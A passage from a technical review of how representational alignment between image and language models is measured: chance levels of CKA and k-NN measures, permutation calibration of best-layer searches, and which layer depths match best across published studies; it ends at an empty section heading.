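4. Dividing gives √(dx × dy)/(n − 1), which is about d/n when both layers have width d.

When d isn't small compared with n, Sx and Sy are themselves noisy, and the chance level is closer to d/(n + d), which approaches 1 as the layers get wider. For an image layer of width 768 and a text layer of width 4,096, compared on 1,024 items, the chance level would be about 0.59. Larger models tend to be wider, so raw CKA can rise with model size even if nothing else changes.

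Real layers are less extreme, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling the captions among the photographs:

chance CKA = √(Px × Py)/(n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a layer's variation is effectively spread over. It equals d if the variation is spread evenly and 1 if it all lies in one direction. For two layers with participation ratios of 20 and 50, chance CKA on 1,024 items would be only 0.03, however wide the layers are.

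This explains why the score rose when the triangles were loosened. When the triangles are tight, the photographs vary mainly in which triangle they belong to, and P is about 1.7. Loosening them raises P to about 3.8, which raises chance CKA from 0.37 to 0.55. The score rose by 0.06 and the chance level by 0.18, so the agreement beyond chance shrank.

Width inflates CKA even when the layers really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers each combine a shared signal with independent noise, CKA tends to 1 as both get wider while n stays fixed. If the true value is 0.25, the arithmetic above gives about 0.63 at width 1,024 and about 0.85 at width 4,096, again on 1,024 items. They also compared image networks from the DINOv2 family with networks from another family on the same WIT photographs. The correction needed for CKA grew with the combined width of the two layers, with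 a correlation of 0.88.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the kernels, where each item is compared with itself. Shuffling the captions reorders these entries but keeps them on the diagonal, so they line up with the other kernel's diagonal even when nothing else does. RSA leaves out self-comparisons, and its chance level is zero. Unbiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the rest of the formula to match. Its average for unrelated layers is also zero, and with 1,024 items a score would typically be within about 0.001 of that.

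Null calibration works for any measure. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions at least 200 times, recompute the score each time, and take a threshold t that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.59, a raw CKA of 0.65 would become 0.15. The method assumes that any caption could be swapped with any other, so a dataset with several captions per photograph needs shuffles that keep each group together. (A study that reports the best of many layer pairs needs a further correction, which the next section covers.)

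The participation ratio can change from layer to layer within a network, so the chance level of raw CKA can differ between cells of the layer grid. A peak in raw CKA at some depth might therefore show only where the vectors are most spread out. Mutual k-NN has the same chance level in every cell.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Question it answers | Scale | Symmetric | Chance level for one pair of layers |
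|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | Do items have the same nearest neighbours? | Local | Yes | k/(n − 1) |
| CKNNA | Do they, and are the similarities to those neighbours in proportion? | Local for small k | Yes | About k/(n − 1) for small k |
| Cycle k-NN | Does a step in one layer and a step in the other lead back? | Local | No | About 0.09 for k = 10, n = 1,024 |
| CKA | Do the broad outlines of the two arrangements match? | Global | Yes | Up to about d/(n + d), or 0 if unbiased |
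| RSA | Do the layers rank all pairs of items in the same order? | Global | Yes | 0 |
| Linear predictivity | Can a linear map compute one layer's vectors from the other's? | Global | No | About 0 on held-out items |

To find the depth at which two networks align, it makes sense to use a measure whose chance level is the same for every pair of layers, such as mutual k-NN, RSA or unbiased CKA. Using both a local measure, like mutual k-NN, and a global one, like RSA, is better still. If mutual k-NN is high and RSA is low, the layers group items similarly but arrange the groups differently. In the opposite case, the overall arrangement is similar but the nearest neighbors differ.

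Cycle k-NN and linear predictivity are useful when the direction matters, as long as a study reports both directions. Linear predictivity is the most relevant of the six for connecting an image model to a language model, because a connecting layer can do the same rotating and stretching as the fitted map.

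## Searching all layer pairs without inflating the result

A 12-layer image model and a 24-layer text model have 288 pairs of layers, and any of the measures above can score each pair. The layer grid is the table of these scores, with one row per image layer and one column per text layer. Here is an invented grid for two very small models.

| | Text layer 1 | Text layer 2 | Text layer 3 | Text layer 4 |
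|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Image layer 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Image layer 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Most studies report only the highest score in the grid, here 0.13. This best-layer score is appealing because comparing only the two models' last layers would give 0.08 and miss the better match next to it.

The practice of searching all layers comes from neuroscience. Huh and colleagues were inspired by *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which compared object-recognition networks with neural activity measured in experiments to find which are most like the primate brain. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a network should correspond to a given brain area, so trying all the layers is reasonable. But a 12-layer network has only 12 candidate layers for one brain area, compared with 288 candidate pairs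 when it is matched with a 24-layer text model.

### Why the maximum rises with depth

If the captions had nothing to do with the photographs, each cell of the grid would score its chance level plus or minus some luck. A single cell would be about as likely to fall below its chance level as above it, but the highest-scoring cell would be one of the luckiest. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, while the best of ten rolls averages 5.8. Deeper networks have more cells to search, so their best-layer scores can be higher even if they agree no better. Gröger and colleagues call this the depth confounder.

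They also prove a limit on its size. Let μ be the chance level and M the number of layer pairs. Assume that the probability of any one cell exceeding μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ reflects how much chance scores fluctuate. The probability that at least one of the M cells does so is then at most M × exp(−t²/2σ²). This limit is below 1 only when t is larger than σ√(2 log M), and from there it shrinks very fast. The maximum is therefore unlikely to be much further above μ than that, and its average satisfies

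expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and C = 3 is large enough for any grid with at least two cells. The cells don't have to be independent, because the sum of their probabilities is an upper bound either way.

The square root of log M is 2.38 for the 288 layer pairs above and 2.60 for the 864 pairs of a 24-layer image model and a 36-layer text model. Tripling the number of pairs raises the allowance for luck by only 9%.

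The bound can correct for the search only if σ is known. For a score between 0 and 1, σ could be as large as 0.5, which would put the limit well above 1. For mutual k-NN with 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, σ for chance scores is typically only about 0.001. If the layer pairs were independent and their scores roughly normal, the expected maximum would be about 0.0126 for 288 pairs and 0.0129 for 864, compared with 0.0098 for a single pair. This increase of about 0.003 is small compared with a best-layer score of 0.1 or more.

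Sample size matters much more. With 100 items instead of 1,024, the fluctuations are about nine times as large, and the expected maximum over 288 pairs would be about 0.13, compared with 0.10 for a single pair. The depth confounder is therefore a serious problem mainly for small samples and weak agreement.

Real layers aren't independent, though. Each transformer block adds to the output of the block before it, so adjacent layers tend to have similar neighbour lists. The 288 cells therefore behave like a smaller number of separate tries, and nobody knows that number in advance. With raw CKA, the width confounder also makes the maximum more likely to fall in a cell with a high chance level.

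### Calibrating the maximum

Shuffling the captions solves this problem too, as long as the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data. Statisticians have used this approach for maxima since the 1990s and call it maxT. Gröger and colleagues adapt it to layer grids.

1. Score every cell with the captions in their true order, and record the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions among the photographs, using the same new order at every text layer.
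3. Recompute the whole grid and record its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new shuffle each time, until there are K = 200 shuffled maxima.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled maxima and the real one from lowest to highest. The threshold t is the 191st of these 201 numbers, which leaves ten above it, or just under 5%.
6. Rescale the real maximum s to (s − t)/(1 − t), as for a single pair.

Each shuffle must use the same order for all the text layers. If the teddy bear's caption moves to the photograph of the mountain road, it has to move there at every layer. Adjacent layers then stay as similar to each other as they were, so the shuffled grid has as many effectively separate tries as the real one. A different order for each layer would remove that similarity and raise the shuffled maxima, making the test too strict.

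Herbst and colleagues found a highest score of 0.143 between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B on WIT, from a grid of about 864 cells. If shuffling gave a hypothetical threshold of 0.015, the calibrated score would be (0.143 − 0.015)/(1 − 0.015), or 0.130, so luck in the search would account for very little of the result.

The same shuffles also give a p-value, the probability of a maximum this high if captions and photographs were unrelated:

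p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1)

If no shuffled maximum reaches 0.143, p is 1/201, or about 0.005, which is the lowest value 200 shuffles can give. If captions and photographs were unrelated, the true order would be one more random order, so it would have a 1 in 201 chance of producing the highest maximum.

A p-value at this floor therefore carries no information about how strong the agreement is. An observed maximum of 0.016 would also have p = 0.005 if all the shuffled ones were lower. Gröger and colleagues used 500 shuffles on 204 pairs of vision and language models, which put the floor at about 0.002. All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level, and most were at the floor, so only the rescaled scores could distinguish among them. (They also corrected for the number of model pairs, since about ten of 204 unrelated pairs would pass a 5% test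 by luck.)

Two hundred shuffles of 864 layer pairs require 172,800 scores, but shuffling captions only relabels the neighbour lists, so the slow part of the calculation happens only once. Gröger and colleagues measured 52 milliseconds per layer pair for 200 shuffles of mutual k-NN on a single graphics card, or about 45 seconds for 864 pairs. Fewer shuffles would save little time and make the results somewhat less reliable. In their tests with 50 random seeds, thresholds settled by about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores for unrelated data needed 100 to 200.

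The threshold corrects only for choices that the shuffled runs repeat. A researcher who tries two text readouts and three values of k, then reports the best combination, has searched six grids, so steps 1 and 3 should include all six.

It is also unfair to compare a searched score with an unsearched one. Herbst and colleagues initially compared separately trained models, scored at their best layers, with systems such as CLIP, scored at the final layers where training had aligned them. They therefore searched the layers of those systems as well. SigLIP 2's score on COCO rose the most, from 0.285 to 0.301. No other score rose by more than 0.006, and the result of the comparison did not change.

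### A test on layers that share nothing

To check the method, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models. They drew every number in every layer independently from a normal distribution, so the true agreement was zero everywhere. Each model had between 2 and 128 layers, which gave between 4 and 16,384 layer pairs to search. Each layer had eight times as many dimensions as there were items, like the widest language model in Huh and colleagues' comparison. They measured agreement with linear CKA.

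The raw maximum was higher with 128 layers than with 2, although there was no real alignment in either case. The calibrated maximum stayed stable at all depths. Because the artificial layers were independent of one another, this is close to a worst case, and real networks of the same depth would probably show less inflation. Most of the raw score was unrelated to depth, since the approximation in the previous section puts chance CKA at about 0.89 for a single pair at this width.

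Gröger and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, calibrating each cell separately and then taking the maximum of the calibrated scores. That maximum still rose with the number of layers. When each cell has its own threshold, about 5% of chance scores exceed it. In a grid of four independent cells, the probability that at least one score exceeds its threshold by chance is 19%. In a grid of 16,384, about 820 do on average, and taking the maximum selects the highest of them. Calibrating each cell separately corrects for differences in chance level between cells, but not for selecting the highest score.

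### From "some pair agrees" to "these layers agree"

A calibrated maximum above zero is evidence that two models agree at some pair of layers, but it doesn't identify which pair. Shuffling destroys the agreement in every cell at once, so it can only test whether a cell's score is better than no agreement. In the grid for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, the score of 0.143 was at image layer 21 and text layer 30, but this doesn't establish that the models agree at exactly those depths, because a cell with a score of 0.14, 0.10 or even 0.05 would also be far above the threshold of 0.015.

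Whether layer 21 really matches better than layer 20 depends on another kind of luck, namely which photographs are in the sample. The fixed WIT sample gives no estimate of this. For CLIP and similar systems on COCO and DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.006 across repeated draws. If WIT is similar, the best cell's lead over cells a few thousandths below it may not survive a new sample. (The risk is somewhat smaller than the standard deviation suggests, because cells scored on the same photographs tend to rise and fall together.)

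A claim about where models align should be backed by the full grid of layer-pair scores, because a maximum of 0.13 could come from a broad region of similar scores or from one high cell surrounded by scores of 0.03. Real agreement should usually form a region, since adjacent layers are similar. An isolated peak is more likely to be luck or a numerical artifact, such as an outlier that the cap on extreme values failed to remove at one layer.

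Herbst and colleagues published complete grids for several pairs of models on WIT and DOCCI. Zhang and colleagues did the same for cycle k-NN and described a zone of high scores instead of a single best layer pair. The grids also showed that the measure's two directions differed across all the layers, not just at the best layer pair.

A study can also report the band of near-best pairs, which includes every pair scoring within a stated distance of the maximum. In the invented grid at the start of this section, only the scores 0.12 and 0.13 are within 10% of the maximum, so the band consists of image layer 3 paired with text layers 2 and 3. The distance should reflect how much scores vary between samples. If their standard deviation is 0.005, a distance of 0.001 is too small, because it could exclude pairs that score below the maximum only through sampling noise.

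Another useful summary is the best score in each row, which is 0.03, 0.10 and 0.13 in the invented grid. These scores show how well each image layer aligns with its best-matching text layer. The calibration procedure also works for such summaries, provided that we compute the same summary for each shuffled grid.

The most direct evidence comes from repeating the search on new samples and counting how often each layer pair scores highest. If a dataset is too small for fresh samples, random subsets are a reasonable substitute. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws items with replacement, is a poor choice for nearest-neighbour measures because it puts several copies of the same item in the gallery, and those copies would be one another's nearest neighbours in both models.

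Choosing a layer pair on one sample and scoring it on another also removes a bias that calibration leaves in place. Even when agreement is real, the highest-scoring pair probably leads partly by luck, so its score will tend to drop on new data. A single pair chosen beforehand also needs no correction for the search. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a model of chest CT scans to a language model. They selected the models and layers on one group of patients and reported results on a separate set of 3,002 scans.

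### How stable the chosen pair is

Two studies have checked what happens when the search is repeated. The more direct check is in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the Structure Guide You*, where Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) connect existing image and text models using relatively few captioned pictures. They connected the pair of layers with the highest mutual k-NN. To see whether this choice was reliable, they repeated it 100 times on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 items. They report consistent results across repeats and subset sizes, and used about 5,000 items for the final choice to be safe.

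Their k was about twice the cube root of the number of items, which gives roughly 9 neighbours for 100 items and 34 for 5,000. So the neighbours were the closest 9% of the gallery in the smallest subsets and the closest 0.7% in the largest. Consistency over that range suggests that the choice doesn't depend on one particular neighbourhood size.

However, random subsets of one dataset can't show whether the same layers would win with different pictures or another style of caption. The choice also depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues connected the same two models at the layers chosen by CKA and at those chosen by mutual k-NN with k = 10, using the same linear method without their added regularisation. On CIFAR-10, an image classification test, accuracy was 74.5% with the CKA choice and 88.1% with the mutual k-NN choice. On STL-10, a similar test, it was 87.9% with the CKA choice and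 79.4% with the mutual k-NN choice. These large gaps suggest that using the two measures led to different layers, so a claim about the best-matching depth is incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

The main experiments in *Back into Plato's Cave* select the best layer pair with a gallery of 1,024 items and keep that pair for galleries of up to a million. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a gallery of a million than in one of 1,024, so the comparison depends on finer distinctions, which another layer pair might capture better. If so, some of the reported drop in alignment in large galleries would be due to keeping the pair chosen at 1,024 items.

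Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the search at six gallery sizes from 1,024 to a million. In one version they chose a new layer pair for each neighbourhood size k, and in the other they chose the pair at k = 10 and used it for all other values of k. They also subtracted the average score for shuffled captions to correct for the search. In both versions, alignment at small fixed k still fell as the gallery grew, so the original choice of layers doesn't explain the drop.

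The scores could follow the same downward trend whether the best pair stayed the same or moved by several layers, so this result doesn't show whether its location changes. To find out whether broad subject matter and fine distinctions align at the same depth, one would have to compare the best pairs, or preferably the whole grids, at each gallery size.

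## Which depths agree most

In the published layer grids, the image layer that best matches a text model is nearly always close to the end of its network, at a relative depth of about 0.9. The best text layer varies more by model, from about three-quarters of the way through to the very end, and on some measures even early text layers match well.

### Best layer pairs on a common scale

Two studies report exact layers. Herbst and colleagues found the highest alignment score between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B at image layer 21 and text layer 30. Gröger and colleagues, in their 2025 work on connecting existing models, list the best layer pairs for four other model combinations. Their image models are the large and giant versions of DINOv2, ViT-L (about 300 million parameters) and ViT-G (about 1.1 billion).

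| Text model (layers) | Best layer | Relative depth | Image model (layers) | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 30 | 0.83–0.86 | DINOv3 ViT-L (24) | 21 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 25 | 0.78 | DINOv2 ViT-G (40) | 36 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Llama 13B (40) | 29 | 0.73 | DINOv2 ViT-G (40) | 36 | 0.90–0.93 |
| RoBERTa (24) | 24 | 1.00 | DINOv2 ViT-L (24) | 22 | 0.92–0.96 |
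| RoBERTa (24) | 24 | 1.00 | DINOv2 ViT-G (40) | 38 | 0.95–0.98 |

The lower value in each range applies if the first block is number 1, and the higher value if it is number 0. For the text models of Gröger and colleagues, the RoBERTa rows remove most of the doubt. RoBERTa, an English language model from 2019, comes in versions with 12 and 24 blocks, so a layer 24 can exist only in the larger version, and only if its first block is number 1. The Llama layers presumably follow the same numbering. (The paper describes both Llamas as Llama 3 models, but Meta never released a Llama 3 with 13 billion parameters. The 13B models of the two earlier generations both have 40 layers, so the relative depth is the same for either.)

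On the image side, all five positions lie between 0.88 and 0.98, a narrow band considering how much the studies differ. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 WIT pairs and ten neighbours, while Gröger and colleagues used about 5,000 COCO pairs and 34 neighbours. Mutual k-NN has the same chance level for every pair of layers, so differences in chance can't explain the position. The band may be specific to this type of image model, because all five pairs involve DINOv2 or DINOv3. The image network that Acevedo and colleagues found most semantic near its middle might well match text at a different depth.

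Of the four text models, the three that predict the next token match best at a relative depth of 0.73 to 0.86, while RoBERTa matches best at its last layer.

For the three next-token models, the best image layer is at a later relative depth than the best text layer, so pairing layers at equal relative depths would miss the best match. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares layers by the displacements between items, reports a different pattern between two image models, where similarity is concentrated along the diagonal of the grid, which pairs layers at the same depth. Herbst and colleagues found three broad blocks along that diagonal with mutual k-NN above 0.3, and a peak of 0.538 among the later layers. Image networks thus seem to pass through similar stages in a similar order, and mainly the last stage resembles anything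 in a language model.

The text positions are later than work on language models alone would suggest. Skean and colleagues often found that layers near the middle were best for classifying and clustering texts, and Lad and colleagues proposed that a network starts converting its features into candidates for the next token about halfway through. A peak at 0.73 or 0.86 would fall inside that conversion stage. The two findings are compatible if the candidates themselves describe the scene. Partway through the bear's caption, plausible next words include other things that might be on a bedroom floor, so a vector that encodes several of them still carries information about the picture.

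### The last layer and the training objective

In the grids of Herbst and colleagues, the final layers never gave the highest score, and in some cases they were far below it. Wang and colleagues scored the final layers of Qwen3-14B and DINOv2 on WIT at 0.078, about half the 0.143 that Herbst and colleagues found at the best layers of two closely related models. This comparison gives a rough idea of the size of the drop, although some of the difference could be due to the models.

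The usual explanation for the text side is that the last few layers specialise in choosing the next word, which can depend more on grammar than on the scene. After "leans against a", for example, the final layer needs to represent "dresser" or "wall" strongly, while the colour of the bear's hat helps little in predicting the next word.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide indirect evidence by comparing language models with one another. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how different models arrange 1,456 words by these directions. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, average agreement, measured with an unbiased form of CKA, rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 at a relative depth of 0.87. At the end of a network,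 each word's direction is by definition the fixed vector the model uses to score that word as output, and agreement for those vectors was only 0.64. So agreement between language models also seems to peak shortly before the end. However, this measure concerns single words and their effect on the output, so it can't show that the same layers would align with vision models.

Training can also make alignment peak at the final layers. CLIP's training pulls its final image and text vectors together, and on WIT and COCO no other pair of its layers scored higher than the final pair. The depth of the peak therefore depends partly on what the last layer is trained to do.

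RoBERTa's result fits this account. It was trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of the words it had to predict were left visible, so the last layer's vector for "bear" has to represent "bear" in its context instead of the word after it. Averaging those vectors gives something like a summary of the caption's words, which is more useful for matching a picture than an average of next-word predictions. In RoBERTa, unlike in the Llama models, every token's vector can also draw on the whole caption.

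The comparison can't separate these causes. RoBERTa differs from the Llama models in objective, attention, size and training data, and it is only one model. Some widely used versions of RoBERTa were also trained further to give similar sentences similar vectors. If Gröger and colleagues used such a version, its last layer would have been optimised for nearly the same property that mutual k-NN measures. A cleaner test would compare Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Alibaba made by training the same base model to produce vectors for text search. If the objective determines which layer aligns best, that layer should be closer to the end in Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

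A comparison of language models suggests that training a model to produce vectors for search changes which of its layers agree most with another model's. Herbst and colleagues found that two text-generating models often agreed most in their later layers. When they compared a text-generating model with NV-Embed-v2, which was trained to produce such vectors, the agreement was mostly in early to intermediate layers. The two kinds of model apparently have similar early layers and diverge in later ones because they produce different kinds of output.

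The drop also depends on which tokens are averaged. Late text layers aligned best when Wang and colleagues averaged generated tokens instead of caption tokens. One possible reason, which no one seems to have tested, is that a model predicts its own text much better than it predicts a human caption. Late layers encode the likely next word, and in generated text that word usually does come next, so the average over many tokens again represents the words of the description.

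The drop is smaller on the image side. The best layer is two to four blocks before the end by the first numbering and one to three by the second. The DINO models learn by matching the final output of one copy of the network to that of another, so their last blocks may also be somewhat specialised for that task.

### Whether the peak moves with model size

Very little evidence bears on this, and the two comparisons available in the table point in different directions.

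Llama 13B has more layers than Llama 3 8B and matches the same image layer at an earlier relative depth (0.73 compared with 0.78), a difference of about two layers. But the 13B model is from an earlier generation and was trained on far less text, so size may not explain the difference.

For images, the comparison is better controlled because both networks are DINOv2 models paired with RoBERTa. The best layer is number 22 of 24 in ViT-L and number 38 of 40 in ViT-G, the same distance from the end. Its relative depth is 0.02 to 0.03 greater in ViT-G, but one layer of ViT-L is 0.04 of its depth, so the measurement can't resolve a shift this small. Changing the text model has at least as much effect, since ViT-G's best layer moves to 36 when either Llama replaces RoBERTa.

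Zhang and colleagues compared one pair of small models, Qwen2-0.5B and a base-size vision transformer. Their cycle k-NN heatmap also shows the highest alignment in the upper layers of both networks. So a late peak doesn't require billions of parameters, but a heatmap for one pair isn't enough to detect a shift of a few layers.

A proper test would compare the full grids for one model family in several sizes, such as the five BLOOMZ models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same captions and several fresh samples. Large studies have already calculated these grids to find the maximum. Publishing the position of each maximum alongside its value would do much to answer the question.

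### Early text layers and late image layers

He and colleagues measured linear predictivity between every image layer and every text layer. They used 1,000 COCO images with their captions, two sizes of DINOv2, and several sizes of BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. Scores were low when both layers were early and rose through the middle and later layers.

Linear predictivity can differ by direction, so He and colleagues also measured how well each network's layers predict the other's. Even early text layers predicted late image layers well, but not earlier ones. Early image layers predicted no text layer well, and prediction of the deeper text layers improved gradually with the depth of the image layer. Scores were also higher overall for predicting images from text than for the reverse. The same pattern appeared on 1,000 images from Flickr8k and with three more families of language models (Qwen, Phi-3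 and SmolLM).

This agrees with Herbst and colleagues on images but less on text, where they found alignment mainly in later layers. The difference could come from the measures, because a fitted map can use only the directions in an early text layer that concern objects, while mutual k-NN also reflects the length and phrasing of the captions.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* supports the broader version of the result. In its grids, nearly every text layer aligns with deep image layers and not with shallow ones. The paper's alignment measure doesn't fit a map from one space to the other, so the pattern isn't specific to regression.

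He and colleagues conclude that text networks move away from surface form faster than image networks do. A simpler possibility is that the text network doesn't have to do much because a caption already names the objects in the picture. The word "bear" is in the input, while an image network has to detect the bear from pixels.

The arithmetic of mean pooling shows how far this could go. Before the first block, each token has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on its neighbours. For a caption of m tokens with vectors e₁ to eₘ, the pooled vector is their average, and a linear map W turns it into

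W((e₁ + … + eₘ)/m) = (We₁ + … + Weₘ)/m

Each term on the right is a fixed prediction for one word. The regression can therefore learn the average late-layer DINOv2 vector for pictures whose captions contain "bear", "hat" or "dresser", and predict a new picture's vector by averaging the vectors for the words in its caption. It uses only the text network's word list. This method should predict late image layers, which encode objects, and do badly on early ones, which encode colours and textures that short captions rarely mention.

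It would also explain the weaker results in the other direction. An early text layer encodes the caption's exact words, and an image doesn't determine whether its caption says "a man riding a bike" or "a cyclist on the road". Linear predictivity averages over every number in the target vector, so this unpredictable variation lowers the score. If deeper text layers discard some of it, they become easier to predict from images, even if they contain no more information about the scene.

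He and colleagues ran an experiment that helps decide between the two accounts, although they designed it for another purpose. They reduced the captions to nouns, or to nouns and verbs, or shuffled all the words. In the main set of models, none of these changes significantly lowered the scores for predicting images from text, as one would expect if the map relied on the names of objects. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that alignment collapses when the word order is scrambled.

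Predicting text from images did get worse, most clearly for scrambled captions (t = 22.8 across eight pairs of models, compared with 3.6 for nouns only). But here the scrambled caption is the target, and its vectors partly reflect a random word order that no image could predict. The scores would therefore drop even if the image model had no information about word order.

In the three added families, however, all three changes significantly lowered the scores in both directions, including the prediction of images from scrambled text (t = 8.9). Reordering words wouldn't change a pure average of their vectors, so these models must be using something more. Part of the drop could occur because a language model may process unnatural text badly at every layer. The t-values measure how consistent the drop was across the eight pairs, not how large it was.

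All of these caption tests used a layer near the end of the text network. The most informative test would score the plain average of the input word vectors and repeat the scrambling at early layers. Until someone does that, object naming seems enough to explain the alignment at early text layers, and the later rise probably reflects some real processing of the sentence. Murphy and Brostow's figures suggest a similar division among language models. Fixed word vectors alone reached 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the models at their best.

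An early text layer can align with images if the model is trained to connect the two. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) studied Gemma 3, a Google model that feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model. For each of several hundred concepts, such as "Jupiter", the study took the concept's text vector at a given layer and optimised an image until its own vector at that layer pointed the same way. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season. This is consistent with the late peaks in image models, because layer 1 here belongs to the language model, and a picture reaches it only after passing through the whole image encoder. The match is again between a late stage of image processing and an early stage of text processing, though Gemma was trained to connect them.

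### The directional gap in cycle k-NN

Zhang and colleagues drew a much larger conclusion from another asymmetry. They calculated cycle k-NN in both directions for 22 image models and 29 language models on 1,024 WIT pairs. The average was 0.577 when the first step was among the captions and 0.566 when it was among the photographs. They take the gap of 0.010 to mean that image models move towards the structure of language more than language models move towards that of images.

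The grids are consistent with the other evidence on depth. Alignment scores were highest at intermediate to late layers of both networks, and the language models had a zone of high scores in their upper layers whether they were compared with an image model or a model of 3D shapes.

The gap between the directions is small, about ten items in 1,024, but consistent. It was positive for 530 of the 638 model pairs, and its average was positive for each of the 22 image models, although one average rounds to 0.000. These 22 averages are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because every image model was tested on the same 1,024 pairs and compared with the same set of partner models.

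The more serious objection comes from the paper's own control experiment. Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of artificial point clouds with the same underlying shape, such as clusters, rings or a rolled-up sheet, and made one cloud up to five times more dispersed than the other. The gap appeared as soon as the dispersion differed, and it grew with the difference. Because these points involved no training, modality or convergence, a gap between two fixed spaces can't show that one is moving towards the other.

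The paper accepts density as the mechanism and treats it as part of the explanation, on the view that language is an especially compact code. Its evidence is the average distance between items at each layer. In image models this distance grows steadily with depth. In language models it grows and then shrinks, and these models are most compact at roughly the layers where they match image models best.

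However, average distance can't be the whole cause. Cycle k-NN uses only the order of neighbours, so shrinking every distance in a space by the same factor would leave the score unchanged. In the artificial data, the dispersed cloud had more noise added, which disturbs the order of neighbours as well as spreading the points out. The gap may therefore exist only because photographs have noisier neighbourhoods than captions do. To show movement, a study would have to follow models through training or find a gap that changes with scale. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between the gap and model size, from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters.

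This study also reports an average mutual k-NN of 0.385 between image and language models on WIT, a figure that needs checking before anyone builds on it. Herbst and colleagues, with the same k and number of WIT pairs, found 0.143 at the best layers of two strong models, and even CLIP's own image and text encoders reached only 0.199. The study's scores within each modality, 0.502 for image models and 0.562 for language models, are close to those in other work.

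That figure also seems too high given the study's cycle scores. A shared neighbour is close to the starting item among both the photographs and the captions, so it gives the cycle a good chance of returning to that item. If that chance is one in two for each shared neighbour, an item with four would return with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The reported rate of about 57% fits better with one or two shared neighbours, or a mutual k-NN of 0.1 to 0.2. This calculation is rough because items differ in how many neighbours they share, but it favours the lower values found elsewhere.

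The paper also describes its text readout inconsistently, as the last token in one place and mean pooling in another, and this choice affects the scores. In its per-model table, CLIP's base model scores lower than MAE's (0.447 versus 0.552), and the smallest supervised network scores higher than the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. Some rows may have the wrong labels, since Huh and colleagues found that CLIP aligned with language models more closely than image-only models did. The qualitative finding about depth doesn't depend on these numbers, but the 0.385 shouldn't serve as an estimate of how well image and text models agree.

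### Printed words and photographs in one image encoder

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, asked at which depth, if any, an image encoder represents a photograph of a horse and the printed word "horse" in the same way. They used no language model. Instead, they gave a single image encoder both photographs of objects and images of the objects' names, printed in various fonts and sizes on various backgrounds.

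Their main test used 143 object classes with 50 photographs each. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the classes from photographs and tested it on printed words, then did the same in reverse. They rescaled accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. They also trained and tested classifiers on photographs alone and on printed words alone, to see at which layers the encoder could recognise each.

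In a CLIP encoder of about a billion parameters, recognition of photographs rose steeply from a relative depth of 0.4, and recognition of printed words from 0.6. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only after 0.9. Encoders of similar size trained with the DINO and MAE methods recognised both photographs and printed words well by a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer. The results were similar on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

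Spelling could produce some of this transfer, so Karki and colleagues paired 90 class names with unrelated words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both printed words. The photograph was more similar to the correct word only in CLIP's deepest layers.

Transfer doesn't strictly require captions in the training data. A DINO encoder with 7 billion parameters showed some transfer in its deep layers, while versions with 300 million and 2 billion parameters showed little. The largest model was also trained on more images (8 billion compared with 2 billion), so its size may not explain the difference. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on images selected for containing text helped only modestly.

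The 0.9 from this study and the 0.9 in the table above come from tests that measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Mutual k-NN compares only the arrangements in two spaces, whereas a classifier that transfers from photographs to printed words needs both kinds of picture to occupy the same region of one space. If an encoder arranged printed animal names exactly as it arranges photographs of animals, but in a separate region, the classifier would still fail. Unlike a language model that receives tokens, the encoder also has to learn to read.

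The failure of the billion-parameter DINO encoder doesn't conflict with DINOv2's agreement with language models, because DINOv2 can group photographs of horses with photographs of donkeys, much as a language model groups their captions, without being able to connect either animal to its printed name. The curve for recognising photographs is more relevant to the comparison between two models. In CLIP it begins to climb at depth 0.4, well before the depth at which image layers match text best, so an image layer that can tell objects apart doesn't necessarily arrange scenes similarly to a language model.

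## What the best-matching layers share, and how finely

An image layer and a text layer can have similar nearest neighbours because both encode the details of a scene, or merely because both separate animals from buildings. Telling which is closer to the truth requires experiments beyond the best-layer score, such as editing the inputs, discarding parts of the vectors or adding many more candidate neighbours.

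### Editing the pictures and captions

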